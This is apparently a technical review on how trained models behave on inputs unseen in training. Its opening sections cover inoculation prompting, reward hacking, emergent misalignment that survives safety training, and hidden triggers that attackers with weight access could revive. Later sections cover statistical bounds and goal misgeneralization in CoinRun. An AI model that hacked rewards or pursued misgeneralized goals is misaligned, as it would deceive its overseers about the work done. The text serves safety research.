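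At this rate, the chance that 100 independent samples contain no misaligned answer is (1 − 0.0041)^100, or 0.66, so a tester who used exactly the right prompt would still miss the problem about two times in three. By the 3/n rule, the tester would need about 730 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. The tester would also have to think of asking for a Python string.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models had learned reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them safety training on chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment on chat-style tests to zero. Up to 70% of the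 original misalignment remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

### Training on the model's own answers

In most experiments so far, the training answers came from a different model, but most reinforcement learning of language models is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own answers. On-policy data is probably safer, because a model that writes its answers under the inoculation prompt and then trains on them under the same prompt already gives such answers, so the average gradient is close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues had to filter the answers so that the model had something to learn. In one experiment, they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a".

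They had models write confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that called for them. In two further experiments, the excuse was in the user's message, which said that the insecure code or bad security advice was for teaching. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight questions when the training prompt, or a similar note about teaching, was present:

| Model and training data | Answers by another model | The model's own answers |
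|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |

On-policy data helped a great deal in some cases but hardly at all for Qwen3-32B. However, knowing which model wrote an answer gives only a rough idea of how much the model in training has to change. In another experiment, the researchers collected answers from five models and sorted them by the probability that the model in training assigned to them. After training on the most probable answers, 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers and 2.7% of Qwen3-32B's were misaligned under the training prompt. After training on much less probable answers, the rates were 8.7% and 15.8%. So Qwen3-32B also benefits when the training answers are close enough to what it would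 have written.

Training on reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer, might also help, since they can contain the innocent reason for a wrong answer. Under the training prompt, 6.3% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were misaligned when the researchers removed the reasoning from its training examples, and 3.1% were when they left it in. With the reasoning, 17.0% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, no better than the 15% to 16% in the earlier trivia experiment.

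These experiments imitate reinforcement learning but don't use it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used it to train two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles where they could cheat. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the instruction from training and almost never without it, so their behavior still depended on the prompt even though they had learned from their own answers.

### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

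Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, each with patterns of wording and layout that nobody intended as a signal. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to such patterns. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unwanted code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences come from one coding dataset.

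In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Most answers in that dataset called a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run the library, so it learned to invent the library's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

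A model can learn the wrong rule from a small group of examples in which one feature never varies. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts asked when someone invented a thing they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers corrected the mistake. The claim in the question was false in all of these examples, so the question's form predicted a denial just as well as its content did. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues reduced these false denials by retraining the model either without these examples or with added questions about real inventions.

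They also built a search program, SURF, that looks for such cues without access to a model's training data. It combines features of prompts, such as a language or a topic, generates questions with those features, and keeps the combinations that produce the worst answers. It found failures in every commercial model they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. But SURF took its list of features from Tülu 3's prompts, so it could miss a cue that never occurs in them.

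### Why the response follows a pattern

The overlap reading explains why the data don't determine the response, and Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for it in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They repeated a small set of clean examples, 5% of the training data, until it made up 25% of training. One group of models was trained on these examples under the inoculation prompt, like everything else, and another group was trained on the same examples under various ordinary prompts. The models trained with varied prompts showed less of the bad behaviour under unrelated prompts and kept more of the useful behaviour.

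Unlike a wet-floor sensor or an unseen token, each of which has its own weights, a prompt consists of familiar words, and the model processes every prompt with the same weights. Fine-tuning on one prompt therefore also affects responses to other prompts, especially those that the model represents similarly. This makes the response to a new prompt partly predictable, although the fine-tuning data alone do not identify it.

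Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how well one can predict whether a behaviour learned under one system prompt will stay confined to that prompt. They fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its state without a system prompt, averaged over 10,000 web texts. The further a prompt moved it, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. When models learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the behaviour spread widely to other prompts.

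Zhao and colleagues tested whether the distance matters causally by first training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would without one. When the model then learned reward hacking under the playful prompt, the behaviour spread completely to other prompts. Without this first step, it had been 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation in how far a behaviour spreads, so it can help a developer choose a training prompt but can't establish that the other prompts are safe.

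Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used the pattern to hide the trigger. They replaced the English instruction with a new token, trained the token's embedding to stand for the bad behaviour, and deleted the token before deployment so that users could not type it. They also trained comparison models with an English instruction and clean examples under varied prompts, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had done. Typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of the comparison models' answers misaligned, compared with at most 8% for the models trained with the new token. When the token just kept the embedding of the word "thing", typing something that looked like the token could bring the behaviour back.

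An input that ordinary text rarely resembles can still trigger the bad behaviour. Attackers with access to the weights could find strings that revived much of it in one of the three models and some of it in another. The method also failed for flattery and harassment. Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with a detachable set of extra weights. In three experiments, the simplest version left no new surprising triggers, but on average it kept less of the useful behaviour than a prompt did.

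### Whether to inoculate

According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview. The case for inoculation is strong when the alternative is training on the same flawed data without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a drop from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a larger drop than placebo prompts produced.

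Inoculation can help even when the training prompt is present. In the trivia experiment with answers sorted by probability, 18% to 25% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers under that prompt were misaligned when the model had been trained without the prompt, and at most 8.7% were when it had been trained with it. Inoculation had the opposite effect on the Hitler persona, which never appeared under the training prompt without inoculation but appeared almost every time with it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when a model already strongly associates the trained behaviour with misalignment, which would explain why it works better for reward hacking than for a Nazi persona.

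The favourable results from reinforcement learning don't carry over to every way of applying inoculation prompting. When MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts of existing transcripts and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests. Inoculation is also unreliable when the prompt cannot elicit the bad behaviour. Riché and colleagues found that it failed to stop a model from learning a cipher that the model could not yet write. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that models inoculated against agreeing with users' false claims rarely gave the correct answer instead.

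Where clean data exist, training only on them is better than inoculation. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues varied the prompts for the clean examples, their models still showed more bad behaviour under unrelated prompts than models trained only on clean examples. Developers who use inoculation should test several seeds under the training prompt, paraphrases and negations of it, prompts with the same sentence structure, and prompts about the subject of the bad examples. They should run the same tests on a copy trained without inoculation to tell whether inoculation created a trigger or the trigger was already there.

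## Bounding the loss at values never seen in training

Tests on a trained policy show how it responds to a new input value, but engineers deciding whether to deploy it also need to know how much return it could lose. The training data alone can't determine this loss, but combined with an assumption, they can confine it to a range. Statisticians call this partial identification. A stronger assumption gives a narrower range, but if the assumption is false, the true loss may lie outside that range.

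Suppose the parcel robot's return on a delivery always lies between 0 and 1. It averages 0.9 on dry floors, where the wet-floor sensor reads 0 as it did throughout training. In the new buildings, 10% of deliveries will involve a wet floor, and nothing else will change. If m is the robot's unknown average return on wet floors, its overall return is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × m = 0.81 + 0.1m.

### Using only the limits of the return

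Since m lies between 0 and 1, the overall return lies between 0.81 and 0.91. Statisticians call such ranges Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published bounds of this kind in 1990.

The range is 0.1 wide because 10% of the deliveries are unlike anything in training. If the robot stays where it trained, the 3/n rule limits this share to about 0.3% after a thousand deliveries without water, so water can lower the average return by at most 0.003 × 0.9, or 0.0027. To estimate the share for a new building, engineers need cleaning records or sensor readings from that building. The site code is new on every delivery outside building 1, so the share for those deliveries is 100% and the range runs from 0 to 1.

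The limits on the return must also cover the worst possible outcome on a wet floor, which may be worse than anything in the log. If a perfect delivery has a return of 1 and a collision could have a return of −9, the limits are −9 and 1, and the overall return could be as low as −0.09.

Even wide bounds can show which of two policies is better. Suppose a rival policy averages 0.7 on dry floors. The robot's present policy gains 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 over the rival from dry deliveries and can lose at most 0.1 on wet ones, so it is better overall by at least 0.08. If the rival averaged 0.85 on dry floors, the gain would be only 0.045, which is less than the possible loss, so the bounds would not show which policy is better.

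Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, apply the same reasoning to medical treatments. They estimate the effect among patients who could have received either treatment, and assume first the best and then the worst possible outcomes for the rest. Manski's bounds on a treatment effect also allowed for unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients, and always included zero. Susmann and colleagues assume that all such differences have been measured, so their bounds exclude zero if the effect is large compared with the share of patients who lack overlap.

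Researchers can also count thinly covered cases as uncovered. This widens the bounds by the share of those cases, but avoids the noise of estimating their outcomes from a few records. If the robot's log held a single wet run, its engineers would lose little by ignoring that run.

### Assuming how much the new value matters

Huang points out that assumption-free bounds become extremely wide when a large share of the population is missing from a study. She instead calculates how much a missing group would have to differ from the people in the study to change the study's conclusion. Her formula concerns a treatment's effect on each person, but the same algebra works for a policy's return.

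Let V be 1 for deliveries with the new value and 0 for all others, and let p be the share with V = 1. Write m₀ and m₁ for the average returns in the two groups. An estimate from the training data alone is m₀, while the true average is (1 − p)m₀ + pm₁. The bias is therefore

m₀ − [(1 − p)m₀ + pm₁] = p(m₀ − m₁),

which is the share of unseen cases times their difference in outcome.

To put the difference on a standard scale, Huang uses R², the fraction of the outcome's variance that V explains. V has a variance of p(1 − p), so it contributes (m₀ − m₁)²p(1 − p) to the total variance σ². Dividing by σ² gives R², and solving for the difference gives

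|m₀ − m₁| = √(R²σ² / (p(1 − p))).

Multiplying by p gives the size of the bias:

|bias| = √(R² · σ² · p/(1 − p)).

With R² = 0.3, σ² = 0.04 and p = 0.1, the bias is about 0.037. The robot would then average 0.53 on wet floors and 0.86 overall. The formula doesn't give the direction of the bias, but an equally large upward difference would put the return on wet floors above 1, which is impossible.

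The variance σ² covers all deliveries, including those on wet floors, but the engineers can measure variance only on dry floors. If returns vary equally within both groups, the variance on dry floors is σ²(1 − R²), or 0.028 here. Huang's full formula makes this conversion and includes a parameter for how much more or less the unseen group varies. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a grant, so she can only put an upper limit on how much the effects vary between people, whereas the robot's log contains the return of every delivery.

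R² can mislead when the new value is rare. Suppose the robot fails completely on wet floors, but only one delivery in a thousand involves a wet floor. If the variance on dry floors is still 0.028, whether the floor is wet explains less than 3% of the total variance. An engineer who assumed a "weak" influence of 3% would have allowed for total failure without noticing. For rare values, it is safer to think about the difference m₀ − m₁ directly.

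### The overlap robustness value and the Ugandan trial

Huang also summarises a study's sensitivity in one number, the overlap robustness value. It is the size that p and R² must both reach, if they are equal, to move the estimate to a chosen threshold. When both groups vary equally, setting R² = p makes the bias s · p/(1 − p), where s is the standard deviation of the outcome within the study. Solving for p gives

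robustness value = a/(1 + a), with a = |estimate − threshold|/s.

For the robot, s is √0.028, or 0.167. If the engineers need an overall return of at least 0.85, a is 0.05/0.167 = 0.30 and the robustness value is 0.23. Setting both p and R² to 0.23 is only one of many combinations that would bring the return down to 0.85. If floors were wet on 10% of deliveries, R² would have to be about 0.45, which means an average return of 0.4 on wet floors.

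Huang applies the method to the cash-transfer trial in Northern Uganda. She first reweights the participants to resemble the region's population in age, education and other measured characteristics. She then calculates what it would take to reduce the remaining effects to zero:

| | Hours of vocational training | Earnings (Ugandan shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the trial | 337 | 14,000 |
| Effect after reweighting | 207 | 7,220 |
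| Overlap robustness value | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Bias from omitting a group like the under-18s | 193 | 38,490 |

To erase the effect on training, the trial would have to miss 37% of the region's people, and that group would have to explain 37% of the variation in the effect. For the effect on earnings, 18% in both cases would be enough. The earnings result was already weak, with a standard error of 7,140 shillings after reweighting.

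The value of 0.37 is less reassuring given the participants' ages. Huang reports that they were between 14 and 59 and that about 54% of the region's people fall outside this range. Putting p = 0.54 into her formula lowers the required R² to about 0.23 for training and 0.04 for earnings.

The last row of the table comes from a benchmark, in which Huang picks a group that took part in the trial and calculates the bias from omitting a group of the same size and influence. For the under-18s, this bias is slightly too small to erase the effect on training, but it is more than five times the effect on earnings. For people with less than nine years of education, who make up 91% of the region, the bias is 547 hours, so omitting a similar group would erase the effect on training too.

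The robot's engineers could calculate the same benchmark from an input that varied during training, such as the time of day. If time of day explains 5% of the variance in return, they could ask whether water is likely to matter more than that. Water may well matter more than any input that varied, so the benchmark is a reference point and not an upper limit.

The formula fails when p is 1, because V is then the same for every case in use and explains none of the variance. Huang notes that the study then does not indicate how different the new cases are. For example, if a robot moves permanently to building 2, its site code is constant after the move.

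### Assuming that small changes have small effects

If a new input value is close to one from training, the return may be similar too. A Lipschitz assumption makes this precise. It states that the expected returns at two input values x and x′ differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Suppose L is 2 and the wet-floor reading is 0.1 instead of 0. The return can then differ from 0.9 by at most 0.2. Since it can't exceed 1, m lies between 0.7 and 1, and the overall return lies between 0.88 and 0.91. The table shows how the range depends on L and on the size of the shift:

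| New reading | L = 0.5 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.895–0.905 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.875–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 |
| 1 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.81–0.91 |

With L = 2, the lower limit for m falls to zero when the reading reaches 0.45, and from there on the assumption no longer helps. For a sensor that jumps from 0 to 1, L must be below 0.9 for the assumption to improve on the Manski bounds.

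L also depends on the units of the input. The engineers should choose L for the raw reading, because a normalizer that divides a constant input by 0.0001 turns a shift of 0.1 into a distance of 1,000.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) turn this assumption into a general method in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*. They use the log of an old policy, which never took certain actions in certain situations, to estimate how well a new policy would do. The log has no outcomes for those actions in those situations, which is the same kind of gap as a region of inputs that training never covered.

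They estimate the part of the return that comes from the covered region as usual and bound the rest. For an uncovered situation x, the lower bound is the largest value of

μ̂(xⱼ) − L · d(x, xⱼ)

over all covered situations xⱼ, where μ̂ is the outcome a fitted model predicts. The upper bound is the smallest value of μ̂(xⱼ) + L · d(x, xⱼ). One might expect uncovered situations to constrain each other as well, which would require a large optimisation problem. Khan and colleagues prove that they don't add anything. By the triangle inequality, a detour through another uncovered situation is never shorter than the direct route, so it never gives a tighter bound. They also prove that with enough data, no other method can give a narrower range under the same assumption.

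They first tested the method on data about yeast proteins, with eight features and four classes. The new policy chose classes at random according to a fitted model's probabilities, and the old policy was the same except that it never chose a class with a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the range, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true value:

| Assumption | 1,000 records | 4,000 records | 10,000 records |
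|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| L = 2 | 59.7% | 82.7% | 9.5% |
| L = 3 | 64.6% | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| L = 5 | 70.6% | 90.7% | 98.4% |
| Manski bounds | 75.0% | 93.5% | 99.2% |

The collapse for L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because the fitted outcomes in the covered region came to vary faster than the assumption allowed, which left no valid range. The data can therefore rule out a value of L, but a value that passes this check may still be wrong. For example, L = 2 passed with 4,000 records and failed with 10,000.

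A second test used records of which news articles Yahoo showed on its front page and whether visitors clicked. The old policy showed only the more promising half of the articles to users who scored 0.5 or less on one feature. Khan and colleagues evaluated policies with lower cut-offs, which would show all articles to some of these users. With L = 1, their range was 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds for a cut-off of 0.4, where 4.3% of the records lacked overlap, and 73.5% narrower for a cut-off of 0.25, where 16.8% lacked overlap. Relying on the fitted model alone overestimated the number of clicks.

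Khan and colleagues warn against using the method with very many features. By their formula, halving the estimation error takes about 8 times as much data with one feature and about 1,000 times as much with eight.

### Policies that change a dose, and categories without a neighbour

Khan and colleagues left open how to calculate confidence intervals for smoothness bounds. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, do this for policies that change everyone's exposure, for example by cutting pesticide use by a fifth. They compare each uncovered exposure with a nearby covered one, its anchor. The range of possible outcomes extends above and below the anchor's outcome by L times the distance between the two exposures. This range is sometimes wider than the one Khan and colleagues would get from all covered cases, but its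 width is easier to interpret. Placing the anchors slightly inside the covered region also makes confidence intervals possible. In simulations, these intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should, while intervals that assumed overlap contained it too rarely.

Koo and colleagues then examined whether pesticide mixtures affect high blood pressure in mothers. Five of the seven pesticide classes were correlated above 0.8 with another class, so a policy that reduced only one would soon produce combinations that rarely occurred in the data. Methods that assume overlap had suggested protective associations, but these did not hold up once the researchers allowed the outcome to vary modestly outside the covered region.

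Their method requires an anchor in every category of a discrete input, because its assumption limits changes in the outcome only within a category. Records from people in one category therefore can't bound the outcome in another, and the method gives no bound for a category that never occurred in training. The robot's site code is such an input. Its numbers only label the buildings, so building 2's floors need not be more like building 1's than building 10's are. The wet-floor reading does have an anchor at 0, but the engineers still have to supply L.

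### Estimating the slope from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann avoid choosing L by assuming that the outcome's slope outside the training range stays between the smallest and largest slopes inside it. Suppose the robot trained in corridors between 1.5 and 3 metres wide, and its return rose by 0.02 to 0.1 for each extra metre. If it averaged 0.85 at 1.5 metres, then in a 1-metre corridor it should average between 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 and 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84. The upper bound is below 0.85 because the method uses the smallest slope as well as the largest, and the return never fell as corridors got wider.

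For several inputs, they use the slope in the direction from a training point x₀ to the new point x. The lower bound is the largest value, over all training points x₀, of

f(x₀) + (smallest slope in that direction anywhere in training) × |x − x₀|.

The upper bound is the smallest value of the same expression with the largest slope. A variant uses second or higher derivatives instead, which allows the slope to keep changing. The upper and lower bounds are equal inside the training range.

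The width of the range indicates whether a prediction is safe, and it can do so better than distance alone because moving far along an input that has no effect doesn't widen the range. In simulations where half the test points lay outside the training region, the distance to the nearest training point could identify only the points inside the region as safe. The width also identified about half of the outside points as safe.

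Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the method on two real datasets. They predicted the mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area in one, and the age of abalone from shell measurements in the other. They left out one range of sizes at a time and calculated intervals that should contain 80% of the outcomes. Several standard methods fell short of 80% for some of the omitted ranges. The adjusted intervals kept their coverage but were sometimes wider than necessary. These results support the assumption for those datasets, though Pfister and Bühlmann say it cannot be checked in general.

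### Why a constant input has no slope

This method fails for a constant input. If an input z always equals c in training, adding k(z − c) to the return changes nothing in the training data for any number k, but it raises the slope along z by k. Every slope along z therefore fits the data equally well, as does every weight u in the linear case. The theorem that guarantees correct estimates of the bounds requires accurate estimates of the slope along every input, and no amount of data with a constant z can provide them.

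Pfister and Bühlmann's procedure can fail in a way that looks like a good result. It estimates a slope by comparing records with different values of an input. If the input is constant, any slope fits, and software that breaks ties by choosing the slope closest to zero will report zero. The calculated range then has no width, however far the input moves. Engineers should remove constant inputs before running the procedure and bound their effects separately.

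The loss can be easier to bound when an input is only conditionally constant. Suppose the sensor reading varied between 0 and 1 in training, but only in passages wider than 3 metres. In those passages, the robot's return fell by 0.1 to 0.3 as the reading rose from 0 to 1. If the slope stays within that range in narrow passages, a robot that averages 0.9 in dry narrow passages should average between 0.6 and 0.8 in wet ones. This only works because width is a continuous input. If the log just records "corridor" or "loading bay", the method applies to each category separately, and the reading never varied in corridors.

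Other methods that relax overlap also need some variation in treatment. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that researchers can determine a treatment effect without full overlap under assumptions much weaker than linearity. Its conditions still require overlap for some non-trivial set of people, so they don't cover the case where everyone received the same treatment.

### Where the constant can come from

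The data give no slope for a constant input, so the engineers need another source, such as physics. A braking robot stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If water lowers μ from 0.6 to 0.2, a robot moving at 4 metres per second needs 4.1 metres to stop instead of 1.4. Suppose an obstacle comes within 4.1 metres on 20% of deliveries, and water makes no difference on the others. Even if all the deliveries with an obstacle fail on wet floors, the average return there drops by at most 0.2. The overall return is therefore at least 0.88, the same lower limit as with L = 2 and a reading of 0.1, but this limit holds for any reading. The argument fails if water also makes the robot skid in turns.

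Engineers may also know that an input should have no effect at all. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, examine when a classifier can still find the right label after something has moved outside its training range. They show that the answer depends on what the changed property affects:

- If the property itself determines the label, extrapolation is impossible without further assumptions.
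- If it leaves the label alone but may alter everything the classifier observes, as a new camera angle does, extrapolation is possible for moderate shifts, provided that the classes look sufficiently different.
- If it alters only a small part of what the classifier observes, extrapolation is possible however large the shift. A cow is still recognisable with the moon in the background.

Water on the floor changes the right action, so it belongs to the first case. The site code belongs to the third if it is only a label. Raising the robot's camera changes almost every pixel, so a policy might still work if the camera is raised by a few centimetres but not by a metre. These results show that the right answer can in principle be recovered, but an ordinary training method may not find it.

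### Inputs that varied alone but never together

If each input varied on its own during training, the data contain a slope for every input, but these slopes are enough to predict combinations only if the separate effects are additive. Suppose the robot averages 0.9 with a light load on a dry floor, 0.8 with a light load on a wet floor, and 0.85 with a heavy load on a dry floor. Adding the effects predicts 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 with a heavy load on a wet floor, but the same data are compatible with a robot that always crashes in that situation.

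The August 2026 version of *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* gives conditions under which such data determine the interactions too. Its method, DExtrI, models the outcome as

Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖᵀX + hₖ(ε)).

Each function fⱼ describes the separate effect of one input. Each gₖ is a curve applied to a weighted sum of inputs, βₖᵀX, and captures how the inputs interact. The term ε is random noise, which hₖ reshapes. The method depends on the noise being inside gₖ rather than added to the outcome afterwards.

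For example, let Y = exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε), where x₁ and x₂ are the doses of two drugs and ε is random noise. Increasing ε by 1 has the same effect on Y as changing the dose to raise β₁x₁ by 1. Researchers can therefore use the scatter of outcomes at fixed doses to learn the shape of the curve beyond the values the doses alone can reach. Once they know the curve, β₁ and β₂, they can predict the distribution of outcomes for any combination of doses within the ranges they tested.

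The proof also assumes that the outcome always rises with the noise, that the curves are not polynomials, and that the noise enters different interactions in sufficiently different ways. The neural networks that implement DExtrI don't enforce all of these conditions. A deterministic simulator has no noise, so it lacks the scatter that makes the method work.

The researchers trained DExtrI on tests of single cancer drugs and used it to predict the effects of combinations. They compared it with a neural network that only adds up separate effects, an ordinary neural network, and engression, an earlier method that also puts noise inside the function. The table shows the average squared error, in units of the variance of the training outcomes:

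| Data | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil, 38 drugs | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC, 101 drugs | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

On the O'Neil data, DExtrI was clearly the best, but its typical error was still as large as the standard deviation of the training outcomes. On the ALMANAC data, the additive network did better, so modelling interactions didn't help there.

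In another test, the methods predicted the error rates of small neural networks from their settings. They were trained on 39 runs per task, in which only one of five settings varied at a time. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though it practically tied with engression on one. On the eighth, its error was 3.38, compared with 1.83 for engression.

These results don't extend to an input held constant in training, because the guarantee covers only combinations of values within each input's training range, and a constant input's range is a single point. But they do suggest a modest way to collect data when engineers can't test every combination. Varying each input on its own gives them slopes and an additive prediction, which they can check with a few combined tests.

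### Changes in behaviour and losses in return

When an input is only a label, engineers can bound the loss from changing it by measuring how much the policy's behaviour changes. This doesn't always work for other inputs. Suppose the robot moves to building 2, which is the same as building 1 except for its site code. The engineers take recorded deliveries from building 1, change the site code in every state, and calculate the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities at each step. They add up the distances for each delivery, and the average of these sums over all the deliveries is an upper limit on the expected loss.

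To see why, imagine two copies of the robot that start the same delivery, one in each building, using shared random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. Until their actions first differ, they see the same states apart from the site code, and the probability that they choose different actions at each step is the total variation distance at that state. The probability that they ever differ is therefore at most the expected sum of these distances, and a robot can lose at most the whole return of 1 when they do.

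If the sum averages 0.05, the robot's return in building 2 is at least 0.85, whereas the Manski bounds are 0 and 1. But with 200 decisions per delivery, the distance must average no more than 0.00025 per decision to keep the sum at 0.05. At 4 metres of clearance, the robot that gradient descent produced earlier changed its probability of full speed from 0.88 to 0.73 when the site code became 0, a distance of 0.15. Changes of that size at most steps would make the bound useless.

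For the wet-floor sensor, the measured change doesn't limit the loss, because the floor changes along with the reading. A policy that ignores the sensor has a distance of zero at every step but may still slide into a wall, while a policy that slows down has a larger distance and is probably safer. The robot arms that Cui and colleagues tested showed the same difference between a false reading and a real disturbance.

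The engineers can separate the two parts of the loss. They first run deliveries on a dry floor with the sensor reading held at 1, which measures the loss from the changed behaviour alone. Suppose the robot drives more cautiously and its return drops from 0.9 to 0.87. Estimating the further loss from a wet floor, with the same cautious behaviour, requires a trial on a wet floor or an outside assumption. If the braking calculation still limits this further loss to 0.2, and water never improves a delivery, the return on wet floors lies between 0.67 and 0.87. The overall return then lies between 0.877 and 0.897.

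## Varying the input during training, and how much variation is enough

Engineers who can still change the training can add examples of a new input value, as well as bounding the loss there. The data then begin to determine the policy's response to that value. Engineers have to decide which values to add, how often to include them, and how to reward the policy's actions there. The most precise evidence comes from small games and mazes, where researchers can set the exact share of unusual situations.

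### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of each level, avoids lava and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. Because it is always at the end of the level, an agent that runs to the right earns as much as one that looks for the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 different game levels, each with a coin at the end, and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The variety of the levels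 did not prevent it because the coin's position was the same in all of them.

When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so "reach the end" does not quite describe what it had learned. The critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy had. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

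In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and published exact rates. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding obstacles. A raw success rate therefore needs to be compared with that of a policy that ignores the input.

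Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced the failure further. They did not test shares below 2%, and later experiments in mazes needed larger shares.

### Why a small share can fail

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain when a small share is too small. They compare the true goal, such as getting the coin, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the end. A level is distinguishing if some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly gets less than the best possible return for the true goal. Levels with the coin at the end are non-distinguishing. The shortfall from the best possible return is called regret:

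regret of a policy in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return there.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. Training never finds the perfect policy, so suppose it stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can then pass as near-optimal:

1. In non-distinguishing levels it gets the best possible return, so its regret is 0.
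2. In distinguishing levels its regret is at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
3. Its average regret in training is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.
4. If α is no larger than ε, the policy is within ε of the best, and training may stop there.

The distinguishing levels may be common in deployment. If they make up a share β of the levels there and the policy loses more than C in each, its average return falls short by more than βC. The proof shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which near-optimal policy the training finds, and that depends on inductive bias.

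The same arithmetic also gives engineers a guarantee. Regret is never negative, so a policy with an average regret of at most ε can lose at most ε/α on average in the distinguishing levels. For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Largest possible average loss in them |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

### Minimizing the largest regret

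Domain randomization, the usual way to add variation, draws every batch of training levels from a fixed distribution, so α stays the same throughout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it with training on a minimax regret objective. Under this objective, a second program, called the adversary, chooses levels to maximize the current policy's regret, and the policy is trained to minimize it.

A policy that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the policy improves. If the policy can observe everything relevant about a level, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the one met in use. This bound doesn't depend on the share α,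 so it holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original data.

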